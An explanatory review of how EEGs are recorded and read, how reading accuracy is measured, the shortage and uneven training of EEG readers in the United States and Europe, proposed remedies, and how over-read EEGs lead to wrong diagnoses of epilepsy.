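# The shortage of trained EEG readers and the case for automated EEG interpretation

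## How an EEG is recorded, read and judged

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the electrical activity of the brain through small metal electrodes on the scalp. Alcala‐Zermeno, Katyal and colleagues (2025), in *Seminar in Epileptology*, trace its use in epilepsy to 1933, when Hans Berger published a recording of a patient in an absence seizure, a brief lapse of awareness. Epilepsy, a lasting tendency to have seizures without an immediate trigger, is still the main reason for ordering an EEG, though hospitals also use it on patients who are confused or in a coma. The recording is cheap and technically simple to make but harder to read. A person has to examine the traces by eye, and many of the people who do this have no specialist training in EEG. Some countries have almost nobody who can read an EEG. Developers have built software to take over part of the work, and judging that software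 requires some understanding of what a reader does and how to tell whether a reading is right.

### What the electrodes pick up

Scalp electrodes detect only the summed activity of many nerve cells active at the same moment, because the signal from a single cell is too weak to register through the skull. According to *Review on solving the forward problem in EEG source analysis*, the impulses that cells fire last about 0.3 milliseconds, so those of neighbouring cells rarely coincide. The voltage changes in a cell that receives a signal are weaker but last 10 to 20 milliseconds, long enough to overlap and add up. They also reinforce one another because the cells that produce them stand in parallel, at right angles to the surface of the brain.

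An abnormal discharge usually has to involve 10 to 20 square centimetres of cortex before it shows on a scalp EEG, according to Alcala‐Zermeno and colleagues, although 2 to 4 square centimetres is sometimes enough. The depth and orientation of the source also affect whether it shows. A small or deep source can discharge while the EEG looks normal.

Peltola, Leitinger and colleagues set out how to make a routine recording in *Joint ILAE and IFCN minimum standards for recording routine and sleep EEG*, written for the International League Against Epilepsy (ILAE) and the International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology (IFCN). A technologist attaches electrodes, preferably 25, at standard positions, checks their electrical contact and records for at least 20 minutes. The patient opens and closes the eyes, breathes deeply for at least three minutes and faces a flashing light. Deep breathing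 and flicker can bring out abnormalities, though they seldom do. In three large studies, deep breathing produced discharges missing from the rest of the recording in about 1% to 3% of patients. Discharges are more frequent in sleep, so the standards advise a sleep recording when a patient needs a second EEG. Most of these rules rest on expert consensus because the working group found little good evidence for or against them.

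The reader sees a stack of wavy lines, usually ten seconds to a screen, so a 20-minute EEG fills 120 screens. Each line, or channel, plots the voltage difference between two electrodes, or between one electrode and the average of them all. The choice of pairs is called a montage, and readers switch montages to see the same few seconds in another way. They describe waves by frequency, in cycles per second (hertz, Hz). Delta waves are below 4 Hz, theta waves from 4 to 8, alpha waves from 8 to 13 and beta waves from 14 to 30.

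### The order of a reading

*How to Read an EEG* (Butler, Marcinski Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) gives trainees a fixed order of work. The reader first judges the quality of the recording by checking the display settings, the filters and the electrode placement, then determines the patient's state from the video and the technologist's notes. High, slow delta waves are normal in deep sleep but a sign of widespread brain dysfunction in an awake adult, so a reader who mistakes deep sleep for wakefulness will call a healthy EEG abnormal.

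Then the reader judges the background, the ongoing activity against which anything unusual stands out. In a relaxed adult with closed eyes, its main feature is the posterior dominant rhythm, a smooth rhythm of 8 to 12 Hz at the back of the head that fades when the eyes open. This rhythm averages about 5 Hz in the first year of life and nearly 10 Hz in adults up to 50, so the reader has to know the patient's age. It should match on both sides of the head. By convention, a difference of 1 Hz or more counts as abnormal, though *A revised glossary of terms most commonly used by clinical electroencephalographers* (Kane, Acharya and colleagues, 2017) describes this cutoff as essentially arbitrary.

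Slowing of the whole background in an awake patient suggests encephalopathy, a general disturbance of brain function. The cause may be an infection, a head injury, a sedative drug or something else. Continuous slowing over one region makes a structural lesion such as a tumour or a stroke likely, but does not show which.

The most important step is the search for epileptiform discharges, the brief spikes (20 to 70 milliseconds) and sharp waves (70 to 200 milliseconds) that appear between seizures and support a diagnosis of epilepsy. The IFCN has six criteria for them: the wave is pointed, its duration differs from that of the surrounding activity, it rises and falls at different speeds, a slow wave follows it, it disrupts the background activity, and its spread over the scalp fits a source inside the brain. Four of the six are enough, but Alcala‐Zermeno and colleagues add that a waveform meeting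 only four should occur at least four times in a routine recording before a reader calls it epileptiform.

Such strictness is needed because most sharp-looking waves on an EEG are normal variants or artefacts, according to *Presence of interictal epileptiform EEG discharges implies increased risk of recurrence* (Baykan, Dunne and colleagues, 2025). Normal variants are harmless waveforms produced by the brain, many of them during drowsiness and light sleep. Artefacts come from other sources, such as blinks, muscles, the heartbeat or a loose electrode.

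Routine recordings rarely catch a seizure. The American Clinical Neurophysiology Society (ACNS) defines a seizure on the EEG as discharges averaging more than 2.5 per second for at least ten seconds, or any pattern that clearly evolves in frequency, shape or location and lasts at least ten seconds.

Finally, the reader writes a report. Kane and colleagues recommend a factual description followed by an interpretation that answers the referring doctor's question in words a non-specialist can follow. Free-text reports are hard to compare, so *Standardized Computer-based Organized Reporting of EEG* (SCORE) offers fixed choices instead. For the posterior dominant rhythm, for instance, the reader picks "normal", "abnormal", "no definite abnormality" or "not possible to determine". ACNS's *Guidelines for EEG Reporting* cites a finding that readers agree more often when they choose from a short list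 of terms.

### Who does the work

The technologist records the EEG, notes what the patient is doing, keeps the patient safe and, if a seizure starts, tests whether the patient can respond. The doctor who then interprets the recording may be a general neurologist, an epileptologist or a clinical neurophysiologist. A general neurologist is taught EEG as part of ordinary neurology training. An epileptologist is a neurologist with further training in epilepsy, who usually treats patients as well as reading their EEGs. A clinical neurophysiologist has specialist training in recording and interpreting the electrical activity of the brain, nerves and muscles, and may do little other work.

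These groups differ less in recognising simple EEG patterns than their titles might lead one to expect. Nascimento, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Education Research*, put 30 multiple-choice questions online, each with one short EEG image. Clinical neurophysiologists averaged 82%, technologists 81%, practising neurologists 78% and neurologists in training 72%. The test-takers were volunteers, only 41 of them clinical neurophysiologists, and the examiners had chosen unequivocal examples. Naming a textbook waveform on one screen is easier than finding a doubtful one among 120 screens and deciding what it means for the patient.

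### What an EEG can and cannot settle

Doctors diagnose epilepsy from what happened to the patient. The ILAE definition requires two unprovoked seizures more than 24 hours apart, one seizure and a high risk of another (at least 60% over ten years), or a recognised epilepsy syndrome. NICE's *Diagnosis and assessment of epilepsy*, guidance for the health service in England, starts with a detailed history, eyewitness accounts and any video of the event. An EEG may then support a suspected diagnosis, but NICE tells clinicians not to use it to exclude one.

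According to NICE's *Rationale and impact*, the committee would accept a diagnostic test that missed at most one in ten people with epilepsy and wrongly flagged at most one in ten without it. History and examination by an epilepsy specialist met this standard, but routine EEG did not because it misses too many people. Alcala‐Zermeno and colleagues report that a first recording shows discharges in only 29% to 55% of cases, though repeat recordings raise that to about 90%.

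A positive result can also mislead. Discharges appear in roughly 1% of adults and 2.5% of children who have never had a seizure, in 6% of the elderly, and in about 30% of children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Readers may have mistaken normal variants for some of these discharges.

Baykan and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 4,847 patients to find out how much a genuine discharge should change a doctor's opinion after a first seizure. Among children, 53% had another seizure, which is odds of 53 to 47, or 1.13. A discharge multiplies those odds by 1.91, giving 2.15, or a probability of 68%. Among adults, the starting risk was 40% and the multiplier only 1.39, so a discharge raised the risk to 48% and its absence lowered it to 37%. On these averages, a discharge takes a child past the ILAE's 60% threshold but leaves an adult below it. Most of the studies followed patients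 for far less than the ten years in the definition, and they differed widely in whom they included. The adult figure therefore doesn't justify ignoring a clear discharge, though it does show that an EEG can add little when the history is weak.

EEG is more useful for other questions. It helps to sort epilepsy into types, and some types can't be diagnosed without it. A diagnosis of childhood absence epilepsy, for example, requires bursts of spikes and slow waves at about 3 Hz as an absence seizure begins. In intensive care, EEG can reveal seizures that cause no visible movement. A recording that captures the patient's usual attack is far more informative than one made between attacks.

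### Measuring whether a reading is right

Studies of EEG readers and EEG software use the same few measures. The examples below for sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value are all based on one invented group of 1,000 people, half of whom have epilepsy.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference standard | What the study counts as the right answer | The neurologist's diagnosis after two years of follow-up |
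| Sensitivity | Share of true cases that the test flags | 250 of 500 people with epilepsy show discharges: 50% |
| Specificity | Share of non-cases that the test clears | 480 of 500 people without epilepsy show none: 96% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of positive results that are true cases | 250 of the 270 people with discharges have epilepsy: 93% |
| Area under the ROC curve | Chance that a random case scores higher than a random non-case | At 0.76, the case scores higher in 76 of 100 such pairs |
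| Kappa | Agreement between readers beyond what chance would produce | Readers agree on 84 of 100 EEGs where chance predicts 68: kappa 0.5 |

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common epilepsy is among the people tested. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 people have epilepsy, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The test now gives 25 true positives and 38 false positives, so the positive predictive value drops from 93% to 40%. A positive predictive value measured at an epilepsy centre is therefore a poor guide to the value in a general clinic.

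The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve is used for tests that give a score rather than a yes or no. It plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. An area under the curve of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an area of 1 is perfect. The area does not depend on any one cut-off, so it is convenient for comparing programs, but it does not show how a program performs at the cut-off a hospital uses.

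Kappa measures agreement between readers after correcting for chance. If two readers each call 20% of EEGs abnormal, they would agree on 68% of them by chance (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is their agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, or (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Experts reach a kappa of only about 0.35 to 0.5 for epileptiform discharges, according to *Improving diagnostic accuracy of routine EEG for epilepsy using deep learning* (Lemoine, Toffa and colleagues, 2025).

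The choice of reference standard can affect a test's measured accuracy more than the test itself does. Lemoine and colleagues cite a specificity of 98% for discharges as a sign of epilepsy, while Baykan and colleagues found 72%. The lower figure comes from patients who had all had an actual or apparent first seizure, and the reference standard was whether they had a second.

For the same reason, software that agrees with experts can still get the diagnosis wrong. Lemoine and colleagues assembled a test set of 128 routine EEGs at a Montreal hospital, 81 of them from people whom the treating neurologist eventually diagnosed with epilepsy. The original reports noted definite discharges in 30 of those 81. A program that reproduced the reports exactly would agree with the experts on every recording but miss 51 of the 81 from people with epilepsy.

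The Montreal team trained its own program on the final diagnosis instead. It reached an area under the curve of 0.76, against 0.69 for discharges alone, a gap too small to be statistically significant in so few recordings. Its sensitivity and specificity are hard to use, because the counts behind them add up to 167 recordings. Diagnosis is an imperfect standard too. The neurologists could consult the EEG reports when they made it, which makes the reports look more accurate than they are. The patients with epilepsy were also much younger than the others, and most took antiseizure drugs, some of which alter the EEG, so a program might learn to recognise youth and medication. Using agreement with experts as the standard avoids that problem, and for some questions there is no better standard, since only other readers can judge whether a particular wave is epileptiform.

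### Three jobs for software

Marking events is the narrowest job. The program lists the moments in the recording at which it detects a discharge or a seizure, and a reader looks at each one. Researchers compare the program's marks with experts' marks and count the misses and false marks. A false mark takes a careful reader a few seconds to reject, but it can lead a reader without the training to reject it to a wrong diagnosis.

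Classifying a whole recording means giving one answer for all of it, such as normal or abnormal, or a probability of epilepsy. The Montreal program cut each EEG into overlapping windows of up to 30 seconds, estimated a probability for each window and took the median. Researchers can judge this kind of classification against either expert readings or patients' eventual diagnoses. A single answer is quick to use but harder to check than a list of marks, because the program need not identify any particular wave.

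Writing a report is the broadest task, and attempts to automate it predate the current language models. In 2014 *Computer-Assisted Interpretation of the EEG Background Pattern* described a program that measured five properties of the background, including the frequency of the posterior dominant rhythm, asymmetries and diffuse slowing, and entered them in a draft for reviewers to verify. The program chose from set categories, so a reviewer could mark each entry right or wrong. Free prose is harder to score because a report can read well and describe the background correctly but leave out the one discharge that mattered.

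## Who reads EEGs in the United States and Europe

A neurologist in the United States may interpret EEGs without a fellowship, a specialist certificate or any minimum amount of training, as Fernandez, Moeller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Curriculum Innovation*. A fellowship is further training, often a year, that some doctors take after residency, the years of supervised hospital work in which they learn their specialty. Residents also learn some EEG, but the amount varies between hospitals. The situation is similar in several European countries. As a result, many of the doctors who read EEGs have no specialist training in reading them. Nobody appears to have counted what share of recordings these doctors read.

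### Readers without specialist training

More American neurologists perform EEG than any other procedure. *EEG Education in Child Neurology and Neurodevelopmental Disabilities Residencies* (Katyal, Sheikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that 56.9% of respondents did so in a survey of American Academy of Neurology (AAN) members. Other papers round this to 60%. The figure is old, from a report published in 2011. The American Clinical Neurophysiology Society (ACNS) describes the academy's 2009 survey, in which 2,380 practising neurologists received the long questionnaire and 41%, fewer than a thousand, returned it. About a third of respondents named EEG as a focus of their practice, which suggests that reading EEGs is a secondary part of the job for many who do it.

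The best evidence on readers' training comes from child neurology, a field the American Academy of Pediatrics and the Child Neurology Society surveyed in 2015. *The child neurology clinical workforce in 2015* (Kang, Bale and colleagues, 2016) reported that many child neurologists had no formal training in reading EEGs or treating epilepsy. Among those who read EEGs and treated epilepsy, more than half had learned EEG only in residency.

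That share may have fallen since. In 2024 data from the American Medical Association (AMA), 105 of the 138 child neurologists who had finished residency and had known plans were going on to more training, though the data do not specify the field. In 12 of the 29 residency programs that responded to Katyal and colleagues, between 41% and 60% of residents went on to a fellowship in clinical neurophysiology or epilepsy.

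*Neurology resident EEG training in Europe* (Nascimento, Gavvala and colleagues, 2022) surveyed all 47 national neurology societies and received 32 replies. In half of the countries, general neurologists were either among the usual EEG readers or the only ones. Because the survey counted every country equally, regardless of its size or how many of its EEGs general neurologists read, it shows that the practice is common in Europe but not how many patients it affects. Specialist training in Europe can be long. Sándor Beniczky, who trained as a clinical neurophysiologist in Denmark, told ILAE's *Sharp Waves* podcast that his training took two and a half years full-time and covered sleep recordings and muscle tests as well as EEG.

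### The missing count of recordings

Papers on EEG teaching often open by stating that neurologists without a fellowship read most EEGs, as Chen, Chen and Zhu (2025) do in *Current State and Effectiveness of EEG Education for Residents*. ACNS makes the strongest version of the claim in its *Professional Practice Gap Analysis* (2020), which it uses to plan its courses. The document states that physicians with no formal training in clinical neurophysiology, "in residency or fellowship", read most routine EEGs. The 2022 revision repeats the sentence word for word, and neither version cites a source for it.

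Those documents contain surveys of neurologists, numbers of certificates and examination scores, but no counts of recordings. Taken literally, the sentence is also hard to reconcile with ACNS's own figure that three-quarters of neurology residencies provide EEG training. Nascimento, Katyal and colleagues (2025), in *Electroencephalography in Clinical Practice*, more carefully write "a large portion" of EEGs, but their source is the 2011 AAN report, which also counted neurologists rather than recordings.

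Board certificates give a rough estimate of how many EEG readers in the United States lack specialist training. In 2020 the American Board of Psychiatry and Neurology had about 16,414 active certificates in neurology, 2,102 in clinical neurophysiology and 1,990 in epilepsy. If 56.9% of the neurologists read EEGs, there were about 9,300 readers. Even if everyone with a specialist certificate read EEGs and nobody held both, about 5,200 readers (56%) would have had neither certificate.

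The same calculation with ACNS's figures for 2018 gives only 45%, because they list 12,195 neurology certificates. The profession can hardly have grown by a third in two years, so the two totals probably use different counting methods. Some doctors also complete a fellowship without taking the certificate. A fair guess is that about half of readers lack specialist training.

A group's share of EEG readers may also differ from the share of EEGs it reads. Suppose that 56% of readers have no specialist training, but each specialist reads twice as many EEGs as each non-specialist. Specialists would then read 61% of all EEGs, and the common claim that non-specialists read most EEGs would be false.

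Medicare claims could partly show who reads EEGs in the United States. Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has had a specialty code for epileptologists, F6, since July 2024. According to ACNS's *New Epileptology Code Approved by CMS*, the society and two epilepsy organisations requested the code so that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, could collect data on epileptologists' services separately from those of other neurologists. An analyst could now calculate what share of Medicare claims for interpreting routine EEGs came from doctors with the F6 code.

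That share would probably understate specialist reading. CMS's *New Physician Specialty Code for Epileptologists* (2024) explains that doctors choose their own code when they enrol, so an epileptologist who has never changed it still counts as a neurologist. The full list has no code for clinical neurophysiology. Medicare also covers few children. Even so, a share above half would be strong evidence against the claim for older patients, while a lower share would leave it open.

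### Too few specialists, or too few in the right places

In 2013 a team led by Timothy Dall estimated that the United States had 16,366 active neurologists, 11% fewer than it needed. The team expected the number to reach 18,060 by 2025, but expected demand to grow faster and widen the shortfall to 19%, according to HealthDay's *U.S. shortfall in neurologists expected to get worse*. The US government also forecast a 19% shortfall for 2025, but the match is somewhat coincidental because the government assumed that supply met demand in 2013. MGMA's *How practice leaders can address the neurology workforce shortage* criticises that assumption as contrary to the evidence.

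It is hard to tell how accurate these forecasts were. The AAN has 30,500 US members, but not all of them are neurologists, so the number can't be compared with Dall's 18,060. A decade after a 2013 AAN report on the coming shortage, MDedge's *Is the U.S. neurologist shortage insurmountable?* judged the situation worse than the forecast and described "neurology deserts" where patients wait longer and drive farther. The article includes an account of the consequences from Thomas Vidic, an Indiana neurologist who helped write the AAN report.

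The latest official projection, however, shows a 4% surplus of neurologists. In December 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that models the health workforce, projected supply and demand for 35 medical specialties up to 2038. Neurology was one of only five without a shortage, according to Advisory Board's *The physician specialties at the greatest risk of shortages* (2026).

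A change of assumptions could easily remove a 4% surplus. HRSA's *Physician Workforce* (2024), the previous round, projected a shortage of 187,130 doctors across all specialties in 2037, and a year later the agency projected a shortage of 141,160 in 2038. If the model still treats supply and demand as balanced at the start, the surplus means only that neurologists will become slightly less scarce than they are now. The forecast is also for neurologists, not specifically for EEG readers. The number of specialist certificates did grow between 2018 and 2020, by 5% in clinical neurophysiology and 10% in epilepsy.

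American specialists could plausibly read most of the country's routine EEGs if the recordings reached them, so the shortage looks less severe than is often suggested. Definitive Healthcare, a US data company, counted 384,100 routine EEGs in 2021 under the billing code for patients awake and drowsy and 310,573 under the code for patients awake and asleep. That is about 170 a year for each of the roughly 4,100 specialist certificates, or between three and four a week. The true load is heavier because some doctors hold both certificates and some clinical neurophysiologists concentrate on muscle tests or sleep. The company's data may also be incomplete. But even with twice as many EEGs and half as many specialists, each specialist would have about 13 a week.

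The same calculation does not apply to intensive care, where a recording runs for hours or days and someone must review a nighttime seizure promptly. In the AAN's 2009 survey, 16.3% of respondents read continuous EEGs in intensive care, typically two a week, which ACNS considers too few to maintain the skill. ACNS also attributes frequent misreading there largely to a shortage of clinical neurophysiologists trained to read this kind of EEG.

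Neurologists are also unevenly distributed across the United States. The AAN's 2004 census found 11.02 neurologists per 100,000 people in Washington, DC, and 1.78 in Wyoming (summarised in Stone, 2005, *Neurologists Now*). A small national surplus would therefore do little for a hospital in Wyoming. Across all specialties, HRSA expects the supply of doctors in 2038 to meet 95% of demand in metropolitan areas but only 42% elsewhere, according to Becker's *The physician shortage by specialty*.

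The United Kingdom has few neurologists, and they are unevenly distributed. *Epilepsy specialist shortage a 'crisis'* (Wood, 2023) reports 721 full-time consultant neurologists, or one for every 868 people with epilepsy. That is roughly one per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with about five in the United States by Dall's count, though the American figure may include doctors whom the British one leaves out. Northern Ireland has five neurologists who specialise in epilepsy. Within England, neurologists are most concentrated in London, where epilepsy is least common, and scarcest in the North East, where it is most common.

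Every EEG also needs a technologist to record it. The National Association of Epilepsy Centers (NAEC) describes finding qualified technologists as a significant challenge for its members, but national counts of technologists are harder to find than counts of doctors. A shortage of technologists would limit the number of EEGs recorded, no matter how many people or programs were available to read them.

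### What residents learn

A lack of EEG training is a separate problem from a shortage of neurologists, because a town with plenty of neurologists may still have nobody who has learned to read an EEG well. Surveys of program directors in the United States and Europe give an idea of the training residents receive. Katyal and colleagues compare their own results with those of earlier surveys.

| | US adult neurology | US and Canadian child neurology | European countries where general neurologists read EEGs |
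|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 47 of 161 programs | 29 of 88 programs | About half of the 32 countries that replied |
| Average EEG training before graduation | 6.8 weeks | 7.3 weeks | 9.2 weeks |
| Residents typically read many EEGs in a rotation | More than 40 in 34% of programs | More than 45 in 38% of programs | More than 40 in three-quarters of countries |
| No objective measure of skill | 64% | 62% | 31% |

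EEG training during residency varies widely. Among the American adult neurology programs, 14% reported that residents read ten or fewer EEGs in a typical four-week rotation. Across Europe, the EEG training required to graduate ranges from none to 26 weeks. Two of the 29 child neurology programs required no EEG rotation, and three counted attendance alone as success.

Directors are more satisfied with the results than residents are. In 74% of the child neurology programs, directors reported that more than 80% of their residents reached the expected standard by graduation, which in the United States means interpreting common abnormalities and writing a report. Yet about a third of graduating child neurology residents do not feel confident reading EEGs alone, and Chen and colleagues report the same for over half of those in adult neurology. Residents' confidence is a poor measure of their skill,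 and directors' estimates are also unreliable because most programs do not test that skill.

In the online test by Nascimento and colleagues described earlier, residents scored almost as well as clinical neurophysiologists on artefacts (79% against 84%) but well below them on normal variants (73% against 88%). The second gap is more serious because misreading a normal variant can lead to a false diagnosis of epilepsy.

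### More teaching

Chen and colleagues pooled 14 studies that tested residents before and after a course, and found that teaching raised scores by an average of 1.76 standard deviations. That figure includes anaesthetists and intensive care doctors, some of whom started with little knowledge. Among neurology residents, who were tested in eight of the studies, the gain was 0.97 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.22).

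A gain of one standard deviation is large for any kind of teaching, but these studies compared residents with their own earlier scores, so part of the gain may come from having seen the test before. Only three studies tested anyone again after a delay, so there is little evidence that the knowledge lasts. A higher score on selected examples also does not necessarily mean fewer errors in a clinic. In the studies of neurology trainees, average scores after the course still ranged from only about 60% to 81%, on tests of different difficulty.

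The American Epilepsy Society's courses illustrate the difficulty of teaching at scale. Fernandez and colleagues report that 56 residents attended between 2019 and 2021, in small groups led by experts, and that their median score on the same test rose from 60% at the start to 75% at the end. The gain was significant in the two in-person courses but not in the online one. Each year the society received between 95 and 130 nominations for 20 places. It also put a free 40-unit curriculum online, open to anyone. More than 2,300 people completed the first unit, and 164 completed all 40.

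Better residency teaching would therefore help future readers only slowly, and it would rely on specialists who are already scarce in some places. It would not help the thousands of neurologists who finished residency years ago and read EEGs now.

### Practice on a phone

An app can reach those people without taking up an expert's time. *On-demand EEG education through competition* (Barfuss, Nascimento and colleagues, 2023) describes an iPhone contest in which people competed to recognize epileptiform discharges for small cash prizes. Players saw ten seconds of EEG with one waveform marked in red, voted on whether it was epileptiform and learned at once whether they were right. The images came from a collection of 13,262 waveforms on which eight specialists had already voted, and the right answer was "epileptiform" if at least three of them had said so.

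Between July 2019 and April 2021, 2,270 people answered 1.1 million questions. The researchers analysed the 901 players who had answered at least 100. They estimated that average accuracy rose from 68% at the start to 81% after 1,000 questions, compared with 90% for a separate group of nine experts. One player in ten reached the experts' level. Most players answered fewer than 1,000 questions, so the 81% is largely a projection from a fitted learning curve.

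False alarms matter more here than accuracy. With practice, players' false alarm rate fell from 34% to 18% on waveforms that all eight specialists had rejected, but it was still 35% to 38% on those that one or two specialists had called discharges. A rate of 18% is high for someone reading a whole EEG. If a recording contained ten unanimously rejected waveforms and the reader's errors were independent, the reader would have an 86% chance of calling at least one epileptiform.

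The contest also provides little evidence about practising neurologists, since only 14 of the 901 players were neurologists without epilepsy training. They finished at 79% and the 32 epileptologists at 78%, slightly below the players with no background in neurology. These scores are weak evidence that training makes no difference, because the groups were small and players described their own professions. Players also could not change the montage, as epileptologists normally do, and the red box removed the hardest part of the work, which is finding the waveform. The app looks useful and cheap as a supplement to supervised reading, but it has not yet been shown to make anyone a safe reader of whole recordings.

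### Remote reading

An EEG is a digital file, so a specialist can read it from another state. CortiCare, an American company, sells interpretation by fellowship-trained, board-certified clinical neurophysiologists and epileptologists, and presents the service as an addition to a hospital's own neurologists. If the workload estimate above is roughly right, existing specialists could read routine EEGs remotely for most American hospitals.

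The case for remote reading rests mainly on arithmetic and common sense. CortiCare's claims about speed and quality describe a product it sells, and they are not evidence that patients receive fewer wrong diagnoses. Remote reading also needs a technologist at the patient's side, good notes and preferably video, because the reader cannot see the patient in person. Where specialists are scarce across a whole country, sending files between sites only moves the backlog from one site to another.

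A cheaper variant would keep the local neurologist's reading and add a second one. Hospitals commonly do this with electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart), where the doctor on the spot acts on a first reading and a cardiologist later confirms or corrects it. In a 2013 article that Nascimento and colleagues cite, Benbadis asked whether clinical neurophysiologists should confirm EEGs in the same way. A second reading would suit routine EEGs, where a delay of a day or two seldom matters, better than EEGs in intensive care.

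### A certification test

Another approach is to allow only people with proven competence to read EEGs. American neurologists can already earn certificates in clinical neurophysiology or epilepsy, but they don't need one to read EEGs. Between December 2023 and May 2024, Nascimento and colleagues asked neurology professionals whether certification should be required. They received 283 usable responses, from 119 neurologists with specialist training, 83 without it, 75 trainees and six other clinicians. The United States had the most respondents (30%), followed by Peru, Brazil, India and Canada.

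Most respondents (78%) agreed that everyone who interprets EEGs in clinical practice should have to pass an objective test of ability. Agreement was 82% among neurologists with specialist training and 71% among those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers counted neutral answers as disagreement, so those answers did not inflate the figures.

Opinions differed more on who should read routine EEGs. Of all respondents, 71% would allow only neurologists with specialist training. The share was 83% among those who had such training and 55% among those who did not. The restriction would send more work to the specialists, so it is more striking that a small majority of neurologists without the training favoured a rule that would exclude them. Another 14% of respondents would allow both groups. The remaining 15%, including seven specialists, chose the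 odd option of allowing only neurologists *without* specialist training. Some of them had probably misunderstood the question.

The sample is far from typical. The researchers distributed the survey through social media and professional societies, several devoted to epilepsy or neurophysiology, and do not know how many people saw it. People with a strong interest in EEG were probably more likely to answer. Of the respondents, 59% worked in academic medicine and 42% were specialists. By comparison, at most a quarter of American neurologists held a specialist certificate in 2020.

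Part of this bias is easy to correct by reweighting. If specialists made up a quarter of the neurologists, 74% would support a test and 62% would support the restriction. Reweighting cannot correct for the possibility that neurologists who are content with the present system ignored the survey. This could considerably affect the 55% figure, which is based on 83 people.

The test that Nascimento and colleagues envision would present several interactive EEGs of varying difficulty, with correct answers based on expert consensus together with video-EEG or long-term follow-up. It would be a much better test than multiple-choice questions. But although there is agreement that a test is desirable, nobody has shown that passing this one leads to fewer misdiagnoses.

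The two proposals would affect the supply of readers very differently. Restricting routine EEGs to readers with specialist training would exclude perhaps half of current American readers and leave small hospitals dependent on remote reading. A test would let capable general neurologists continue reading EEGs. Practising neurologists scored only slightly below clinical neurophysiologists in the online examination, so a pass mark that most specialists could reach might also admit many generalists. Whether the test also excluded readers who do harm would depend on how closely it resembled a real recording, with its long stretches of normal activity and harmless sharp waves.

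## Misread EEGs and wrong diagnoses of epilepsy

Epilepsy centres regularly see patients who have taken antiseizure drugs for years but do not have epilepsy. In many of these cases someone had over-read an EEG, which means reporting a normal recording, or a harmless waveform in it, as abnormal. This clearly harms patients, but it is less certain how much of the harm specialist training would prevent, because nobody appears to have compared the diagnoses of patients whose EEGs were read by people with and without that training.

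### Harmless waves that look like discharges

Much of the evidence on over-reading comes from Selim Benbadis, who directs the epilepsy program at the University of South Florida. In *Errors in EEG Interpretation and Misdiagnosis of Epilepsy*, Lin and Benbadis (2007) collected 37 patients from their clinic who did not have epilepsy but whose earlier EEGs had been reported as showing epileptiform discharges. They re-read the recordings and found no such discharges. The original reports described sharp waves over the temporal regions, at the sides of the head, in 30 patients, frontal sharp waves in two and generalised spike-and-wave discharges in two. The other three reports were missing. Almost all the supposed sharp waves were ordinary fluctuations in background activity.

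An earlier series, *Overinterpretation of EEGs and Misdiagnosis of Epilepsy* (2003), gave a similar result. In 12 of its 15 overinterpreted recordings, the reader had mistaken simple background fluctuations for discharges. Only three contained a named pattern. Besides memorising the normal variants, readers therefore need to see many normal EEGs to learn how sharp an ordinary background can look.

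The wicket spike, an arch-shaped wave over the temporal region that appears mainly in drowsiness and sleep, probably causes the most misreadings of any named normal variant. Gélisse, Benbadis and colleagues (2024) explain how to recognise one in *Overcoming traps and pitfalls leading to misinterpretation of normal EEG variants*. Wicket spikes usually come in runs, but a single one can look epileptiform, so the reader should compare it with longer runs elsewhere in the recording. If the shape is the same, it is a wicket spike. Wicket spikes also lack the slow wave that follows most true epileptiform discharges.

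Such waves are common in people without epilepsy. Two studies of standard recordings found wicket spikes in fewer than 1% of patients, but they appeared in 15% of patients whose recordings lasted one to eight days. The medical website touchNEUROLOGY cites a study of sleep recordings from supposedly normal people in which 37% had sharp waves over the temporal regions and 68% over the frontal regions, although the study did not clearly define what counted as a sharp wave.

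Many readers also mistake a phase reversal for a sign of epilepsy. In a montage that links electrodes in a chain, neighbouring channels share an electrode, and a wave that is strongest under that electrode makes the two lines swing in opposite directions. This phase reversal shows where the wave is strongest, and normal waves produce it too.

Readers' expectations also contribute to misreadings. In a 2017 talk reported by The Hospitalist, Benbadis described a "history bias" in which a reader who knows that the patient may have had a seizure looks too hard for an abnormality. ACNS recommends describing the recording before relating it to the patient's history, but Nascimento notes in *History Bias in the Interpretation of EEG by Experts* that surveys show readers do not always do so.

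The same bias can work in the other direction. Lin and Benbadis selected 37 patients who were known not to have epilepsy, and the abstract mentions no blinding. Readers who knew the diagnosis may have found it easier to dismiss a doubtful wave.

### Why one report can last for years

A false report of discharges is hard to correct because many people with epilepsy have normal EEGs, so a later normal recording does not rule out epilepsy. If the drugs do not work, the doctor may conclude that the epilepsy is resistant to treatment and prescribe more. Benbadis advises doctors to obtain the original recording and have it reread. According to Alcala‐Zermeno and colleagues, the unnecessary treatment from over-reading can take years to undo.

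A patient wrongly diagnosed with epilepsy risks side effects from drugs that cannot help, and may lose a driving licence, a job or both. The diagnosis also carries a stigma. Over-reading can also harm people who do have epilepsy, if it leads doctors to diagnose the wrong type. Gélisse and colleagues cite a report in which readers mistook wicket spikes for focal discharges in generalised epilepsy. Doctors prescribed carbamazepine, a drug for focal seizures, and the epilepsy got worse.

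A wrong diagnosis of epilepsy also stops doctors from looking for the real cause. Ten of Lin and Benbadis's 37 patients had psychogenic nonepileptic seizures, which resemble epileptic seizures but have a psychological cause and are not treated by antiseizure drugs. Seven had syncope (fainting). Most fainting is harmless, but some is caused by a dangerous heart rhythm, and an epilepsy diagnosis can delay treatment of the heart problem. Lin and Benbadis do not say whether any of the seven had heart disease. Five patients had other conditions, including migraine and a transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain), and the remaining 15 had unexplained symptoms.

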